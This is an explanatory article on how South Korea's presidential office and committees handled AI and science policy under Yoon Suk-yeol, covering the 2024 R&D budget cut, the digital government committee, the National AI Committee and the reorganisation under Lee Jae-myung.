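# Presidential AI governance in South Korea under Yoon Suk-yeol, and what replaced it in 2025

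## The president's science and technology staff under Yoon

Yoon Suk-yeol, a former prosecutor general, was president of South Korea from May 2022 until April 2025. No top-rank aide in his office worked on artificial intelligence alone. Three presidential-level bodies shared responsibility for it. The closest to the president was the science and technology staff inside his office. Yoon also launched the Digital Platform Government Committee in September 2022 to connect government data and services, and the National AI Committee in September 2024 to bring ministers and private experts together on AI policy. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, reorganized this arrangement in 2025 and created a senior aide post dedicated to AI.

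### Ranks in the presidential office

Korean newspapers tend to call the presidential office by its location, which was the Blue House (Cheong Wa Dae) until 2022 and then Yongsan, the district of Seoul to which Yoon moved it. Secretaries do much of the policy work there, each on a fairly narrow subject. A senior secretary, one rank up, runs a whole policy field, such as the economy, and supervises several secretaries. At the top are two or three chiefs: a chief of staff, a national security adviser and, under some presidents, a chief of staff for policy (the "policy chief"), to whom the senior secretaries for policy fields report. The policy chief ranks with a minister and a senior secretary with a vice minister, which gives the policy chief more influence over ministries, as Nam points out in *Yoon reinstates policy chief post to strengthen grip*. In January 2020, under Yoon's predecessor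 Moon Jae-in, the office had three chiefs, 12 senior secretaries and 49 secretaries, according to Ryu's *Blue House Organizational Restructuring*.

A minister heads a department with its own staff, budget and legal powers, and answers for it to the National Assembly. An aide has none of this, but ministries listen because the aide probably speaks for the president. A presidential committee is a group of ministers and private experts that meets from time to time. It is usually based on a presidential decree, a regulation that the cabinet approves and the president issues without a vote in the Assembly.

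Yoon took office on 10 May 2022. On 3 December 2024 he declared martial law, which the Assembly voted down within hours. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, which suspended his powers and put acting presidents in charge. The Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025, and Lee won the election of 3 June. The science staff, whose influence depended on the president's, therefore worked its last six months without an elected president in power.

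### A post that kept changing rank

Park Geun-hye, president from 2013 to 2017, had a senior secretary for science, technology and communications. Moon downgraded the post, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Presidential office to revive senior science secretary post* (2023). He kept a science and technology adviser under the policy chief, and in January 2020 he added a secretary for digital innovation, Cho Kyung-sik, a career official from the communications ministries. Son reported in *President Moon appoints Jo Kyung-sik, EBS Standing Auditor* that the presidential office tied the new job to "DNA", its shorthand for data, networks and AI. The job was a forerunner of the AI post Yoon created four years later.

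Yoon began by cutting the president's science staff. His transition team considered appointing a senior secretary for education and science but settled on one ordinary secretary for science and communications, according to Kim's April 2022 report, *There Is No 'Science' in the Yoon Government Presidential Office*. Ahn Cheol-soo, a software founder who chaired the transition committee, had campaigned on a senior science post and asked Yoon for one. According to Bae's *Yoon's Side*, Yoon's camp told Ahn that the time was not right but that it would reconsider if public demand grew.

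The refusal followed from a general complaint about the Blue House, which Yoon's aide Chang Je-won said had reduced ministries to carrying out its orders (Nam, 2022, *Yoon's foreign policy mentor appointed to lead national security*). Yoon therefore abolished the post of policy chief and cut the number of senior secretaries from eight, by Nam's count, to five. Ryu's figure of 12 probably includes advisers and deputies of the same rank. Responsibility for science went to a secretary under Choi Sang-mok, the senior secretary for economic affairs and a former vice finance minister.

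Kim also reported a plan for an unofficial special adviser on science. Scientists were unimpressed, and one told Kim that civil servants give such an adviser's business lower priority. It is unclear whether Yoon filled the position, and press reports on the later reorganisations of the science staff do not mention anyone in it.

### The 2024 research budget

Placing science under the economic secretary had consequences in the summer of 2023, when the government drew up the next year's research and development (R&D) budget. The dispute that followed involved two sets of figures that are easy to confuse. The total R&D budget covers everything the state spends on research. "Main" R&D is the larger part of that budget and consists of the projects the science ministry supervises.

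The science ministry had drafted a 2024 budget of 25.4 trillion won for main R&D, slightly more than the year before. At a fiscal strategy meeting in June 2023, Yoon told officials to reconsider state research from scratch and to root out what he called a cartel with vested interests in it, according to Park Jae-hyuk's *Gov't criticized for neglecting future growth by slashing R&D budget* (2023). The next steps became public only at a parliamentary audit in October 2025. Ministry documents in Asia Economy's *No Jongmyeon Unveils the Truth Behind R&D Budget Cuts* show that Choi reported to Yoon on 5 July 2023 and then asked for a review that would set the core of the budget at 10 trillion won, a level last seen in 2008.

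Choi's staff added money back to that floor item by item, a method officials called "brick by brick". On 20 July, after an internal meeting that Yoon chaired, the presidential office notified the ministry of a figure of 17.4 trillion won. The ministry argued for more and ended with 21.5 trillion. Bae Kyung-hoon, Lee Jae-myung's science minister, confirmed Choi's role at the audit and apologised to the researchers hurt by the cuts, according to Asia Economy's *Deputy Prime Minister Paek Kyunghoon* (a machine translation that misspells his name). The account calls for some caution because it comes from a ministry that had reason to put the blame elsewhere and was working for the government that replaced Yoon's. But the documents date from July 2023, so they are hard to dismiss as hindsight.

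In August 2023 the government proposed cutting the total R&D budget by 16.6 percent, from 31.1 trillion won to 25.9 trillion. On 21 December the National Assembly restored 621.7 billion won, much of it for basic research and jobs for young researchers. The final budget was 26.5 trillion won (about $20 billion), 14.7 percent less than in 2023, according to Asia Economy's *Next Year's National R&D Budget 26.5 Trillion Won*. The Korea Herald's *National Assembly approves historic 15% cut to R&D budget* (2023) noted that it was the first cut in 33 years.

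Lee Jong-ho, the science minister at the time, blamed the R&D budget cut on reckless spending under Moon, while the opposition blamed a shortfall in tax revenue. According to the audit, the ministry had prepared a plan to deal with waste by restructuring more than a tenth of main R&D and reinvesting the savings in better research, but the plan never went ahead and the budget shrank instead. This suggests that the minister's explanation was wrong, or at least incomplete.

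The effect on AI is less clear. Lee Jong-ho promised more money for it, but the proposal cut state research institutes' AI research budget by more than a quarter, from 95.2 billion won to 68.4 billion, according to figures the institutes gave to a lawmaker, Park Wan-joo, and reported in the Korea Times' *Foreign media question Korea's capability in AI after R&D budget cuts*. The government may have been moving AI money out of state laboratories rather than reducing it, since the science ministry's final budget for 2024 included 1.3 trillion won for using very large AI models in law, medicine and public services.

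The R&D budget recovered to 29.6 trillion won in 2025, still below its 2023 level. In January 2025, acting president Choi Sang-mok promised scientists that the government would spend it swiftly, according to the Korea Times' *Gov't to allocate $20.8 bil. in R&D budget next year* (2025).

### Why Yoon created the senior post

By November 2023, with the budget proposal before the Assembly, the presidential office was again considering a senior secretary for science. Officials said the planned space agency and the arrival of very large AI models had overloaded the one secretary who handled science, according to Asia Economy's *Presidential Office Reviews Internal Organizational Restructuring*. The news agency Yonhap, in a report the Korea Times ran as *Presidential office mulls restructuring; senior science secretary under review*, linked the idea to scientists' anger over the budget. Elections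 were also near, and Yoon's party had just lost a by-election in Seoul.

Yoon announced the post of senior secretary for science and technology on 30 November 2023 as part of a larger reshuffle. He also restored the position of policy chief, which he had abolished, and placed the new senior secretary under it. His office took another eight weeks to find someone for the science and technology post.

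The budget probably mattered more than the workload, though the workload argument is believable. When the appointee, Park Sang-wook, finally met reporters on 25 January 2024, he promised to clear up misunderstandings about the cuts and give his office a noticeable role in that year's budget round, according to Asia Economy's *Yoon Appoints Seoul National University Professor Park Sang-wook*. The president's chief of staff introduced him and praised his determination to reform the R&D system.

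### Park Sang-wook's office

The new senior science secretary was Park Sang-wook (he spells it Sangook Park), an associate professor of science policy at Seoul National University. He had doctorates in chemistry and science policy, the second from the University of Sussex. He reported to the policy chief, by then Sung Tae-yoon, and supervised four secretaries (Son, 2024, *Presidential office names new senior science secretary in R&D push*). Park held the same rank as the economic secretary, and science matters no longer had to go through that office.

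The four secretaries covered R&D innovation, AI and digital policy, advanced bio, and future and strategic technology. Choi Won-ho, a science ministry official who had been the science secretary under the old arrangement, took R&D. Choi Sun, a drug-design specialist from Ewha Womans University, took bio. The strategic technology post was still vacant in late February 2024, according to Asia Economy's *Yoon Appoints Lee Kyung-woo as AI and Digital Secretary*.

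Lee Kyung-woo, who took the AI and digital post, was a computer scientist at Yonsei University with a doctorate from the University of California, Irvine. He worked on machine learning and on networks of connected devices, and had earlier spent six years in LG Electronics' digital television laboratory. The January announcement had described his field only as "digital technology", but the title included AI by the time he arrived. He was the highest-ranking person in Yoon's office with AI as a named responsibility, and was two ranks below the policy chief.

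Legally, Park and Lee could order a ministry to do very little. An aide cannot issue a regulation, approve a ministry's spending or take a decision that the law gives to a minister. The secretariat kept its internal operating rules secret. A civic group, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, asked for them in March 2023 and won its case all the way to the Supreme Court, but the office had still not released them when the legal newspaper 한국법률일보 reported the final ruling in 2025.

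Choi Sang-mok's handling of the research budget that summer shows that an aide could have considerable influence in practice. Soon after seeing the president, Choi, a senior secretary, asked for a "review" that cut a ministry's draft to less than half its size. But he was acting on Yoon's personal order, on a subject Yoon cared about, and the ministry still persuaded the presidential office to restore 4.1 trillion won after the office had given it a figure. There is no comparable account of Park overruling a ministry on AI.

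Park's public remarks suggest he was a coordinator who relied on others for money. In October 2024 he told the broadcaster KBS that the finance minister would chair a new committee on AI computing infrastructure because the plan needed loans from the state-run Korea Development Bank and Industrial Bank of Korea, as well as private capital and budget funds. Park had no vote in the Assembly and no bill of his own. Asia Economy's *Presidential Office: Samsung Crisis Theory Symbolizes Science and Industry Crisis* reports that he pleaded in the same interview for the Assembly to pass the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on AI.

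### The advisory council and the security group

An older body, the Presidential Advisory Council on Science and Technology, held part of the formal authority over research policy. It dates from 1991 and took its present form in 2018, when the government merged it with the council that coordinated ministries' research plans. The OECD's *Science, technology and innovation governance for a new era of innovation* describes its two halves. The Advisory Council gives the president strategic advice from private members. The Deliberative Council reviews and approves research plans and budgets across ministries, which must by law carry out its decisions. The president chairs both, with a civilian as vice-chair.

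The council's mandate is far stronger than any aide's was, but the OECD's reviewers doubted how much it mattered in practice. Their interviewees said that the previous president had barely attended, and the support staff of about 25 looked small for so broad a job. The 2023 episode adds to the doubt, because the figures for main R&D came from the presidential office and its bargaining with the ministry, regardless of the council's formal role.

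On 25 April 2024 the council approved national initiatives for three "game changers": AI and semiconductors, advanced bio, and quantum technology. The AI initiative contained nine technical tasks, among them artificial general intelligence, according to *Korea reveals AI, bio, quantum tech roadmap*, a news report on the web portal Daum. The goal was to rank among the world's top three countries by 2030. Park attended, and the vice-chair, Lee Woo-il, rather than Yoon, ran the meeting, according to Asia Economy's *Promotion of 9 Major Technology Innovation Projects*. The plan gave the coming National AI Committee, on which Park would also have a seat, the job of bringing industry, researchers and government together.

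The Office of National Security, a separate part of the presidential office, handled AI security. On 28 March 2025, a week before the court removed Yoon, it convened a National AI Security Consultative Group under Wang Yun-jong, a deputy national security adviser. The Office of the President's *「National AI Security Consultative Group」 Launched* (2025) lists seven participating agencies: the National Intelligence Service, the ministries of science, foreign affairs, defence and the interior, the privacy regulator, and the Digital Platform Government Committee. It does not list the National AI Committee. Wang warned of misuse and of losing control of AI systems. The group was to meet whenever ministries needed to coordinate. The intelligence service was to serve as its secretariat, supported by a working group of public institutions with AI expertise. Its members were officials at director-general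 level, so it was a forum for sharing information and preparing policy for ministers to decide.

### How much of the work was AI

Judging by its structure, AI made up a quarter to a third of the science office's work. One of the four secretaries handled it, and it was one of three technologies that Park named as priorities on his first day. The share must have risen in the autumn of 2024, when he was explaining the new National AI Committee to the press, but he still spoke about many other subjects. In the KBS interview he discussed AI computing, Samsung's troubles, four small nuclear reactors and a court ruling on carbon targets. Eleven days later, on the news channel YTN, he talked mostly about Nobel prizes, biotechnology and a Czech nuclear contract, and said that biotechnology might be reaching people's daily lives faster than AI, according to Asia Economy's *Presidential Office: Nobel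 Science Prize Possible in Near Future*. Only Lee Kyung-woo had AI in his title, and his job also covered everything digital. In June 2025, Lee Jae-myung's government ended the science post and, as the Korea Times' *Korea names inaugural senior secretary for AI* (2025) reported, appointed the first senior secretary for AI.

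## The Digital Platform Government Committee

While the science staff worked mainly on research, the Digital Platform Government Committee dealt with the government's own use of data and AI. Suppose someone applies for a benefit that depends on who their relatives are. They get a certificate of family relations, which comes from a register under the Supreme Court, from one state office and submit it to another. If the second office can look up the register itself, the applicant does not need to get the certificate.

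The OECD's *Assessment and recommendations*, the opening chapter of its review of Korea's digital government, calls this the "once-only" principle: when one agency has collected a piece of information, the others reuse it. The committee's version of the goal was "no required documents". Its 2023 slides, *Starting the Journey to Digital Platform Government*, list family certificates and land records among the information it wanted from the courts as data that computers can process, rather than as PDF files. "Platform" referred to a further step, in which companies would also use government data and offer public services through their own apps.

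### Origins

Yoon made digital platform government a campaign promise in January 2022. After he won, his transition team formed a task force on it, and on 2 May Ahn Cheol-soo presented nine principles and five tasks. Yoo and Lee reported in *Transition Team* that the task force wanted to end the silos between ministries and to open all public data except what the rules specifically exempted. Ahn hoped companies would combine this data with their own to build new businesses.

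Yoon inherited the presidential Fourth Industrial Revolution Committee, which might have taken on the job. Moon had created it in 2017 to discuss national strategy for AI-era technological change and coordinate ministries' policies, and had strengthened it in 2021 by making the prime minister its co-chair. Kim reports in *Moon Administration's 4th Industrial Revolution Committee Abolished After 5 Years* that the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, told Yoon on 15 July 2022 that the government would abolish it. The day before, Lee's deputy had said that critics thought there were too many committees, and that the ministry was checking how often each one met and whether it could merge some.

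That explanation is incomplete at best, because Yoon appointed Koh Jean to chair the new committee in the same month and launched it seven weeks later. He probably cared more about having a committee for his own programme than about reducing the number of committees. The new committee also had a narrower job than Moon's, which had covered the whole economy's response to new technology. Yoon had no comparable committee for AI until September 2024.

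The Digital Platform Government Committee launched on 2 September 2022 at the presidential office, where Yoon handed letters of appointment to its members, according to Cha, in *President Yoon's Direct Digital Platform Government Committee Launches Today*. The committee's slides give the same date. The OECD's review incorrectly dates the committee to 2023. The OECD may have been thinking of the committee's main plan, which appeared that year.

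### Members and powers

The committee had 23 members. Nineteen, including Koh, the first chair, came from outside government. The other four were the ministers of finance, science and the interior and the head of the privacy regulator. The World Economic Forum's *Digital Platform Government* gives the total as 30, which may reflect a later change or a different way of counting. Private members served two-year terms. Koh later moved to the National AI Committee.

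The private members, many of whom ran technology businesses, worked in six subcommittees: AI and data, infrastructure, services, working methods in government, the technology industry, and information security. Ha Jung-woo, then head of an AI laboratory at the internet company Naver, chaired the AI and data group, whose other members came from Kakao Healthcare and the telecoms company KT. Ha later became Lee Jae-myung's first senior secretary for AI and, by September 2026, standing vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, according to Money Today's *What has President Lee Jae-myung's direct National AI Strategy Committee accomplished* (2026). Another 53 outside experts took part in the subcommittees.

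A secretariat of 64 people supported the committee, drawn from 14 ministries, three local governments and 14 public institutions. It had more than twice the staff of the much older science advisory council.

By law, the committee could only advise. Ryu Je-myung, the official who led its support team, acknowledged this on launch day but said Yoon regarded the committee as "not merely advisory in practice" and had asked members to tell him directly about obstacles, according to Cha in *President Yoon's Direct Digital Platform Government Committee Launched*. "To dispel any concerns", Koh promised to report to the cabinet every quarter and secure enough power to get projects carried out.

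The legal powers over digital government belonged to the Ministry of the Interior and Safety. The OECD's *Strengthening governance, investment, and skills for digital government* traces them to the Electronic Government Act of 2001. Since an amendment in 2007, public bodies have had to consult the ministry before starting any digital project. The ministry approves and prioritises projects, and oversees the government's data centres and the system through which agencies check one another's records. Another amendment in 2021 made it responsible for overseeing public bodies' use of AI and big data.

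If the committee wanted a government office to stop demanding a certificate, it needed the ministry that ran the service to change its rules and computer systems, and usually the interior ministry to help connect the data. If the certificate came from the courts, the committee needed their cooperation too, since they are outside the executive. The committee could propose the change, bring the parties together and complain to the president if one of them refused. Having the interior and finance ministers as members presumably helped. But the committee could do little about a ministry that delayed unless Yoon took an interest.

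### The 2023 plan and its budget

The committee presented its plan to Yoon on 14 April 2023. It aimed by 2026 to let citizens find 1,500 public services in one place and to notify them of 1,021 kinds of benefit for which they might qualify. It expected that no longer requiring documents would save 2 trillion won. Its targets for industry included 10,000 companies selling software over the internet and five AI start-ups worth at least a billion dollars each. For 2023, the plan listed 26 projects costing 143.5 billion won, including a website for young adults and an AI assistant for welfare work.

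On 29 May the committee reorganized itself into 16 task forces, each responsible for one priority, such as benefit notices, required documents or very large AI models. Committee members, outside experts and officials from the relevant ministries sat on them. According to Asia Economy's *Digital Platform Government, Committee Operation Transitions to TF System*, the committee would monitor progress and settle disagreements while the ministries did the work. The change made sense because documents can be counted, so it is easier to tell when a task force on required documents has finished than when a subcommittee on "services" has. In September the committee signed an agreement with Sejong City (2023), the administrative capital, to extend the programme to the regions.

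The draft budget for 2024 cut research spending but more than doubled spending on digital platform government. The committee announced on 4 September 2023 that the total would rise by 507 billion won, or 121 percent, to 926.2 billion. Koh called this proof of Yoon's commitment, according to Asia Economy's *Yoon Government Shows Commitment to Digital Transformation*.

The increase is weaker evidence of the committee's power than it seems. The total was not the committee's own money but covered projects across the ministries, 20 of which had requested a combined 1.4 trillion won. It included 20.5 billion won for a digital identity card and 11.5 billion for a disaster management system, both of which ministries might well have pursued without a presidential committee. The figure was also a proposal that the National Assembly had yet to vote on, so it does not show what the government eventually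 spent.

### Large language models in government

AI took up a small part of that budget. The committee planned to spend 11 billion won, about 1.2 percent of the total, on helping public bodies build services with large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Private companies would supply the models, and the committee hoped for 100 services. The largest item, 75.8 billion won, was for rebuilding old government systems for cloud computing, in which agencies share computers over a network instead of running their own.

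The committee wanted Korea to be the first country to use very large AI models in government, starting with welfare and citizens' enquiries. Its milestones for 2023 to 2025 included a conversational assistant for the public and the use of large models across the administration. Officials would also have to write press releases and reports in formats that AI systems could read.

The committee published guidelines on using large models in the public sector, with procedures and examples, according to the OECD's *Leveraging AI for government transformation*. The interior ministry had published its own guide to ChatGPT for civil servants in 2023, with sample prompts for searching, drafting and translating. The ministry also took charge of a shared AI system for the whole government, although the committee had planned to provide large-model infrastructure through its own data hub.

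Public bodies were using AI well before the committee was set up, so it may have sped up adoption but did not start it. They signed 1,033 contracts for AI systems in 2023, 7.7 times as many as in 2014, according to *디지털에서 AI로, 다시 살펴볼 보완점*, an article by 정, a researcher at the Korea Institute of Public Administration.

### Results

The clearest results concern paperwork. In 2024 the committee reported that fewer procedures required a seal certificate, an official document confirming who owns a personal seal, which many Koreans use in place of a signature. It also reported that public offices had stopped requiring some documents, that Koreans living abroad could prove their identity to banks by phone, and that patients could see their medical records in one place. 정 takes these results from the committee's own report, and the committee had good reason to present its work favorably. Still, the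 results are specific and match what the committee set out to do.

The government did not achieve its wider goal of eliminating silos between agencies. The OECD's review found that old laws still required paper documents or handwritten signatures in otherwise digital procedures. Agencies readily reused data from their own policy area, but legal complexity and incompatible systems often stopped them from using data from other areas. Nearly half of the public institutions surveyed said they lacked the skills or money to carry out the government's data policies in full. The committee was poorly equipped to fix these problems because it could not change laws or pay for staff.

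The use of large models across government also remained only a plan during Yoon's presidency. In August 2026, the prime minister's policy coordination office was still promising to bring an AI work platform to 47 central agencies by the end of the year, according to *12년만의 업무보고 국무조정실 "국정운영 플랫폼으로 자리매김* (정, 2026).

Most of the plan's numerical targets were for 2026, so Yoon lost office before anyone could fairly judge them.

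### Overlapping bodies and changing programmes

The OECD views Korea's digital government favourably overall and credits the committee with helping ministries and companies work together. But it is concerned that coordinating bodies have overlapping roles, which can create new silos whenever a government sets up committees for its own goals. It is also concerned that each president brings a new programme, which can disrupt projects and waste money already spent. Park Geun-hye had "Government 3.0", Moon had the "Digital New Deal" and Yoon had digital platform government.

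The committee's record supports the worry about overlap. Korea already had a council of chief information officers from ministries and local governments to coordinate digital projects. The interior and science ministers chaired it together, and both also sat on Yoon's committee. On AI, the committee and the interior ministry each issued guidance to civil servants and planned shared infrastructure. Some duplication may be useful, since private experts with access to the president can press for changes that a ministry would rather avoid. But the OECD leaves the committee out of its list of eight bodies that share responsibility for governing AI in Korea, which suggests that it had become marginal to AI policy.

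The evidence on changing programmes is more mixed, because the goals changed less than the slogans did. The interior ministry's plan for 2021 to 2025, which dates from Moon's presidency, already included the once-only principle and aimed to move every public-sector system to the cloud by 2025. Yoon's committee set a target of 70 percent of relevant systems by 2026, and later added one of 100 percent by 2030. The targets are not quite the same, since the committee wanted systems designed for the cloud from the start, which is harder than moving old ones there. But a new programme with new definitions and later dates makes it hard to hold anyone to the old target. The OECD's advice to take stock of past results before writing another strategy seems right.

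### How the committee ended

No reliable source establishes when or how the committee legally ended. It still existed on 28 March 2025, when the presidential office included it in the new AI security group. Its website was online that August, though government websites often stay online after the bodies that made them close. The OECD's review, which covers events as late as August 2025, describes the committee in the present tense.

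The decree that created Lee Jae-myung's National AI Strategy Committee on 4 September 2025 also repealed the rules of Yoon's National AI Committee, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Presidential Decree No. 35735 establishing National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee*. The summary does not mention the Digital Platform Government Committee, so it is not evidence that the two earlier committees ended together or that the new one legally succeeded both.

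The committee's work went to the interior ministry (행정안전부). Lee's list of national tasks, published in August 2025, put the ministry in charge of building the world's best "AI government". The ministry drafted rules to turn its Digital Government Innovation Office into an AI Government Office. A year later it presented the cabinet with a strategy for "AI democratic government", which includes round-the-clock AI help with citizens' enquiries and a website where people can propose and debate policies, as 최 reported in *국민주권, AI로 구현… 'AI민주정부' 실현 본격화* (2026). It plans to spend 1.47 trillion won on the programme in 2027, as 강 reported in *행정안전부, 내년 AI 민주정부에 1.47조 투입…클라우드 전환도 확대* (2026).

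Other bodies took on parts of the coordinating role. A meeting of ministers under the prime minister now coordinates data policy across government. In September 2025, a fire at a state data centre in Daejeon shut down 709 government systems, some of which took until the end of December to restore. Two days after the fire began, Lee told the National AI Strategy Committee to redesign how the government manages its information systems, according to 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026). By June 2026 there were also plans for a task force on public AI services modelled on Britain's Government Digital Service, as 박 reported in *[뉴스줌인] 공공 AX-SW시장 윈윈 이끄는 '한국판 GDS' 조직 필요* (2026). The interior ministry leads more clearly than it did under Yoon, but the number of coordinating bodies has not obviously fallen.

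## The National AI Committee

On 4 April 2024 the science ministry launched the AI Strategy High-Level Council, the first attempt to bring ministries and companies together on AI across the whole economy. Neither the science staff nor the Digital Platform Government Committee had done this. The council was co-chaired by the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, and the president of Taejae University, Yeom Jae-ho. Its members were 23 private experts and officials from seven ministries and regulators, according to Smart City Korea's *Government launches 'AI Strategy Highest Level Council'*. The ministry already ran separate forums on AI chips, law, ethics and training, and wanted one group to consider these subjects together.

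The council could only advise. At its first meeting, the ministry presented an estimate, made with the consultancy Bain & Company, that AI could be worth 310 trillion won a year to the Korean economy by 2026. About 60 percent of that would come from lower costs rather than new sales.

### From council to committee

Five days later, at a meeting on semiconductors, Yoon announced that he would turn the council into a National AI Committee and oversee it himself. He told ministries to use it to set priorities for state funding and to find obstructive regulations, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Semiconductor Issue Review Meeting' Hosted*. Yoon probably wanted it under the president because a council run by one minister would have struggled to set spending priorities for the others.

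He asked for a first meeting as soon as possible, and on 25 April the government was planning a June launch, according to Asia Business Daily's *National Artificial Intelligence Committee Launches in June*. But the cabinet did not approve the committee's decree until 30 July. Yoon launched the committee on 26 September at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul, where Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He said the committee would help make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers by 2027, three years earlier than the goal in April's research plan.

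### Members

The decree allowed up to 45 members, and the committee started with 43. Yoon was the chair and Yeom the vice-chair. Thirty members, including Yeom, came from outside government and served two-year terms. The Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024) lists the remaining members as ten officials of ministerial rank, a deputy director of the National Security Office and Park Sang-wook, the senior secretary for science and technology. Park also handled the committee's business as its "secretary", a role separate from his rank in the presidential office.

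The ten were the ministers of finance, education, science, foreign affairs, the interior, culture and industry, and the heads of the media regulator, the privacy regulator and the Digital Platform Government Committee. The labour minister had no seat, although the decree covered the effect of AI on work. The minister for small businesses also had no seat, but submitted a plan to the committee in February 2025.

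The committee divided its work among five subcommittees. Cho Sung-bae of Yonsei University chaired technology and innovation, and Kim Sun of Seoul National University chaired talent and infrastructure. Koh Jean, who had led the Digital Platform Government Committee, chaired industry and the public sector. Kang Min-goo, the head of a law firm, chaired law and regulation, and Oh Hye-yeon, a computer scientist at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), chaired safety and trust.

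None of the committee's three leaders worked on it full time. Yoon was running the country, Park also handled the rest of science policy, and Yeom was still president of his university. Lee Jae-myung's government later made the equivalent of Yeom's post a full-time job.

### What the committee could decide

The committee was to "deliberate and coordinate" AI policy, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Steering AI Policy Direction" Establishment of 'National AI Committee'*. Its subjects included research and investment, data centres, regulation, ethical principles and the effects of AI on education, work and the economy. It had a support group of private experts and officials. The committee could also adopt plans by vote, as it did at its third meeting.

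Like the Digital Platform Government Committee, the National AI Committee depended on ministries to carry out its plans, though it had the advantage of being chaired by the president. Ministries and state banks funded its projects.

It is less clear whether the committee could check up on ministries. In *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), the law firm Shin & Kim compared the committee with its successor and listed three functions as new in 2025: setting a national vision and longer-term strategy for AI, coordinating AI policies and projects between ministries, and checking how well ministries had carried them out. In the firm's view, the old committee had concentrated on giving advice. "Coordinate" in the 2024 description seems to have meant something weaker than the coordination introduced in 2025.

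Yet the computing plan that the committee adopted in February 2025 required ministries to report to the committee every six months and made it responsible for checking their progress. This gave the committee some oversight, but only over that plan, and only because the ministries had included that role in it. Lee was probably already in office by the time the first reports were due.

### The national AI computing centre

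The largest public project Yoon announced at the launch was a national AI computing centre, which would cost about 2 trillion won and give companies and researchers access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models. Park told reporters that the country's computing capacity would grow fifteenfold, to the equivalent of 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Asia Economy's *Presidential Office: "Enactment of AI Basic Law Within This Year"*. Daum News' *Korea Inc. to invest W65tr in AI in 4 years* (2024) reported plans for two centres, but the later plans describe one.

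The government planned to share the cost of all this with private investors through a joint company. The investors would put in capital, and the state-run Korea Development Bank would lend the rest. A presidential official expected work to begin in earnest in 2025 and to finish well before 2030.

The loans gave the finance minister considerable influence as chair of the separate committee on computing infrastructure. The head of the financial regulator and a vice minister of science attended its meeting in early 2025, according to W.Media's *South Korea aims to secure 18,000 GPUs* (2025).

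The science ministry also went ahead with the centre before the National AI Committee voted. It included the centre in the work plan it presented to acting president Choi Sang-mok on 13 January 2025 (Asia Business Daily, 2025), started the project on 22 January and called for bidders the next day. By then the centre was to have the equivalent of at least 15,000 H100s, half the number Park had given in September, though the two figures may rest on different assumptions.

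The committee discussed computing at its third meeting, on 20 February 2025. A month earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled leading American ones, and reported using only about 2,000 chips less powerful than the H100. Some Korean executives took this as a sign that a country with few chips could compete. The science ministry was less reassured, because South Korea had only 1,961 H100s in 2023. Its plan, *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025), compared this with 150,000 each at Meta and Microsoft.

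The plan had three stages:

- Companies and researchers would immediately get more use out of GPUs that public and private data centres already had.
- The government would secure 10,000 advanced GPUs by the end of 2025 and put them in existing private data centres. A state supercomputer would add another 8,000 by mid-2026.
- The centre itself would follow, with 400 billion won in equity by 2030. It could also draw on 2.5 trillion won in state-backed loans, and companies building their own facilities could borrow what was left. By 2030, half its AI chips were to be Korean.

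The ministry illustrated the need for 10,000 GPUs by assuming that a company needed about 2,000 H100s for half a year to develop its own model. Ten companies could then take turns, five at a time, at a cost of about 0.8 trillion won.

On 15 April the ministries published a follow-up to the plan, *'국가 AI역량 강화방안' 후속조치* (2025), alongside a proposed supplementary budget, which would add to the year's spending and needed the National Assembly's approval. The proposal included about 1.8 trillion won for AI, of which 1.46 trillion won was for the 10,000 GPUs. The cost was much higher than in February's example, probably because the government now wanted newer chips than the H100 and had included servers and a system for running them together.

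The joint company did not exist yet, so the ministries proposed that cloud companies buy and house the GPUs and a state agency own them. The government might later transfer them to the centre, now due to open by 2027. It would spend another 172.3 billion won renting 2,600 GPUs from companies for immediate use. The state had therefore decided to pay directly for the first chips of a project Yoon had presented as a joint investment. In July 2025, under Lee, the science ministry announced it would spend about the same sum on 13,000 GPUs, according to the OECD's *국가인공지능위원회*.

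There is little sign that the committee changed the outcome. The science ministry designed the project, the finance ministry oversaw the loans and the Assembly had to approve the extra spending. The committee gave the centre a prominent launch and got ministries to endorse a common plan, which may have helped in the budget round. But the science ministry had called for bidders four weeks before the February vote, so the centre would probably have gone ahead without the committee.

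### The companies' 65 trillion won

The largest figure from the launch was for private investment. Companies said they were willing to invest 65 trillion won (about $49 billion) in AI over four years, and Park promised tax incentives in return, according to Daum News' *Korean companies pledge to invest 65 trillion won in AI*. *South Korea declares 'all-out' effort to be a world AI leader* (Yoo, 2024) listed the computing centre's 2 trillion won separately.

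The pledge averages about 16 trillion won a year, compared with a government AI budget of 1.4 trillion won in 2024 and a planned 1.8 trillion in 2025. It is better evidence of what companies expected to spend than of what the committee achieved, because the committee could not make companies spend the money. The four years also began in 2024, nearly nine months before the announcement, so the total must have included some investment that companies had already made or planned.

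### A committee without its president

The committee held its first workshop on 2 December 2024 to begin work on a national AI strategy. The science ministry said the committee would finish it in the first three months of 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Presidential AI committee to devise nat'l AI strategy early next year* (2024). Yoon declared martial law the following night, on 3 December.

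The Assembly suspended Yoon on 14 December, which left the committee without its only chair, as a columnist noted in Asia News Network's *DeepSeek's advice for South Korea's AI ambitions*. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo became acting president, but the Assembly impeached him too on 27 December. Finance Minister Choi was next in line, as Fortune (2024) had explained the day before.

Choi chaired the third meeting, according to Smart City Korea's *Announcement of 'AI Utilization and Expansion Plan through Fostering AI Startups'* (2025). It is unclear when the second took place. As Yoon's economic secretary, Choi had pushed for the research cuts in 2023. Now he promised GPUs and research money for an elite national team that would build a large language model, and a 1 trillion won project on general-purpose AI (Jie, *Acting president outlines plan to develop 'Korean ChatGPT'*, 2025). The second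 item on the agenda was the small business ministry's *AI 스타트업 육성을 통한 AI 활용 확산방안* (2025). Its target was five AI start-ups worth at least a billion dollars each by 2027. South Korea had none, and the Digital Platform Government Committee had already set the same target for 2026.

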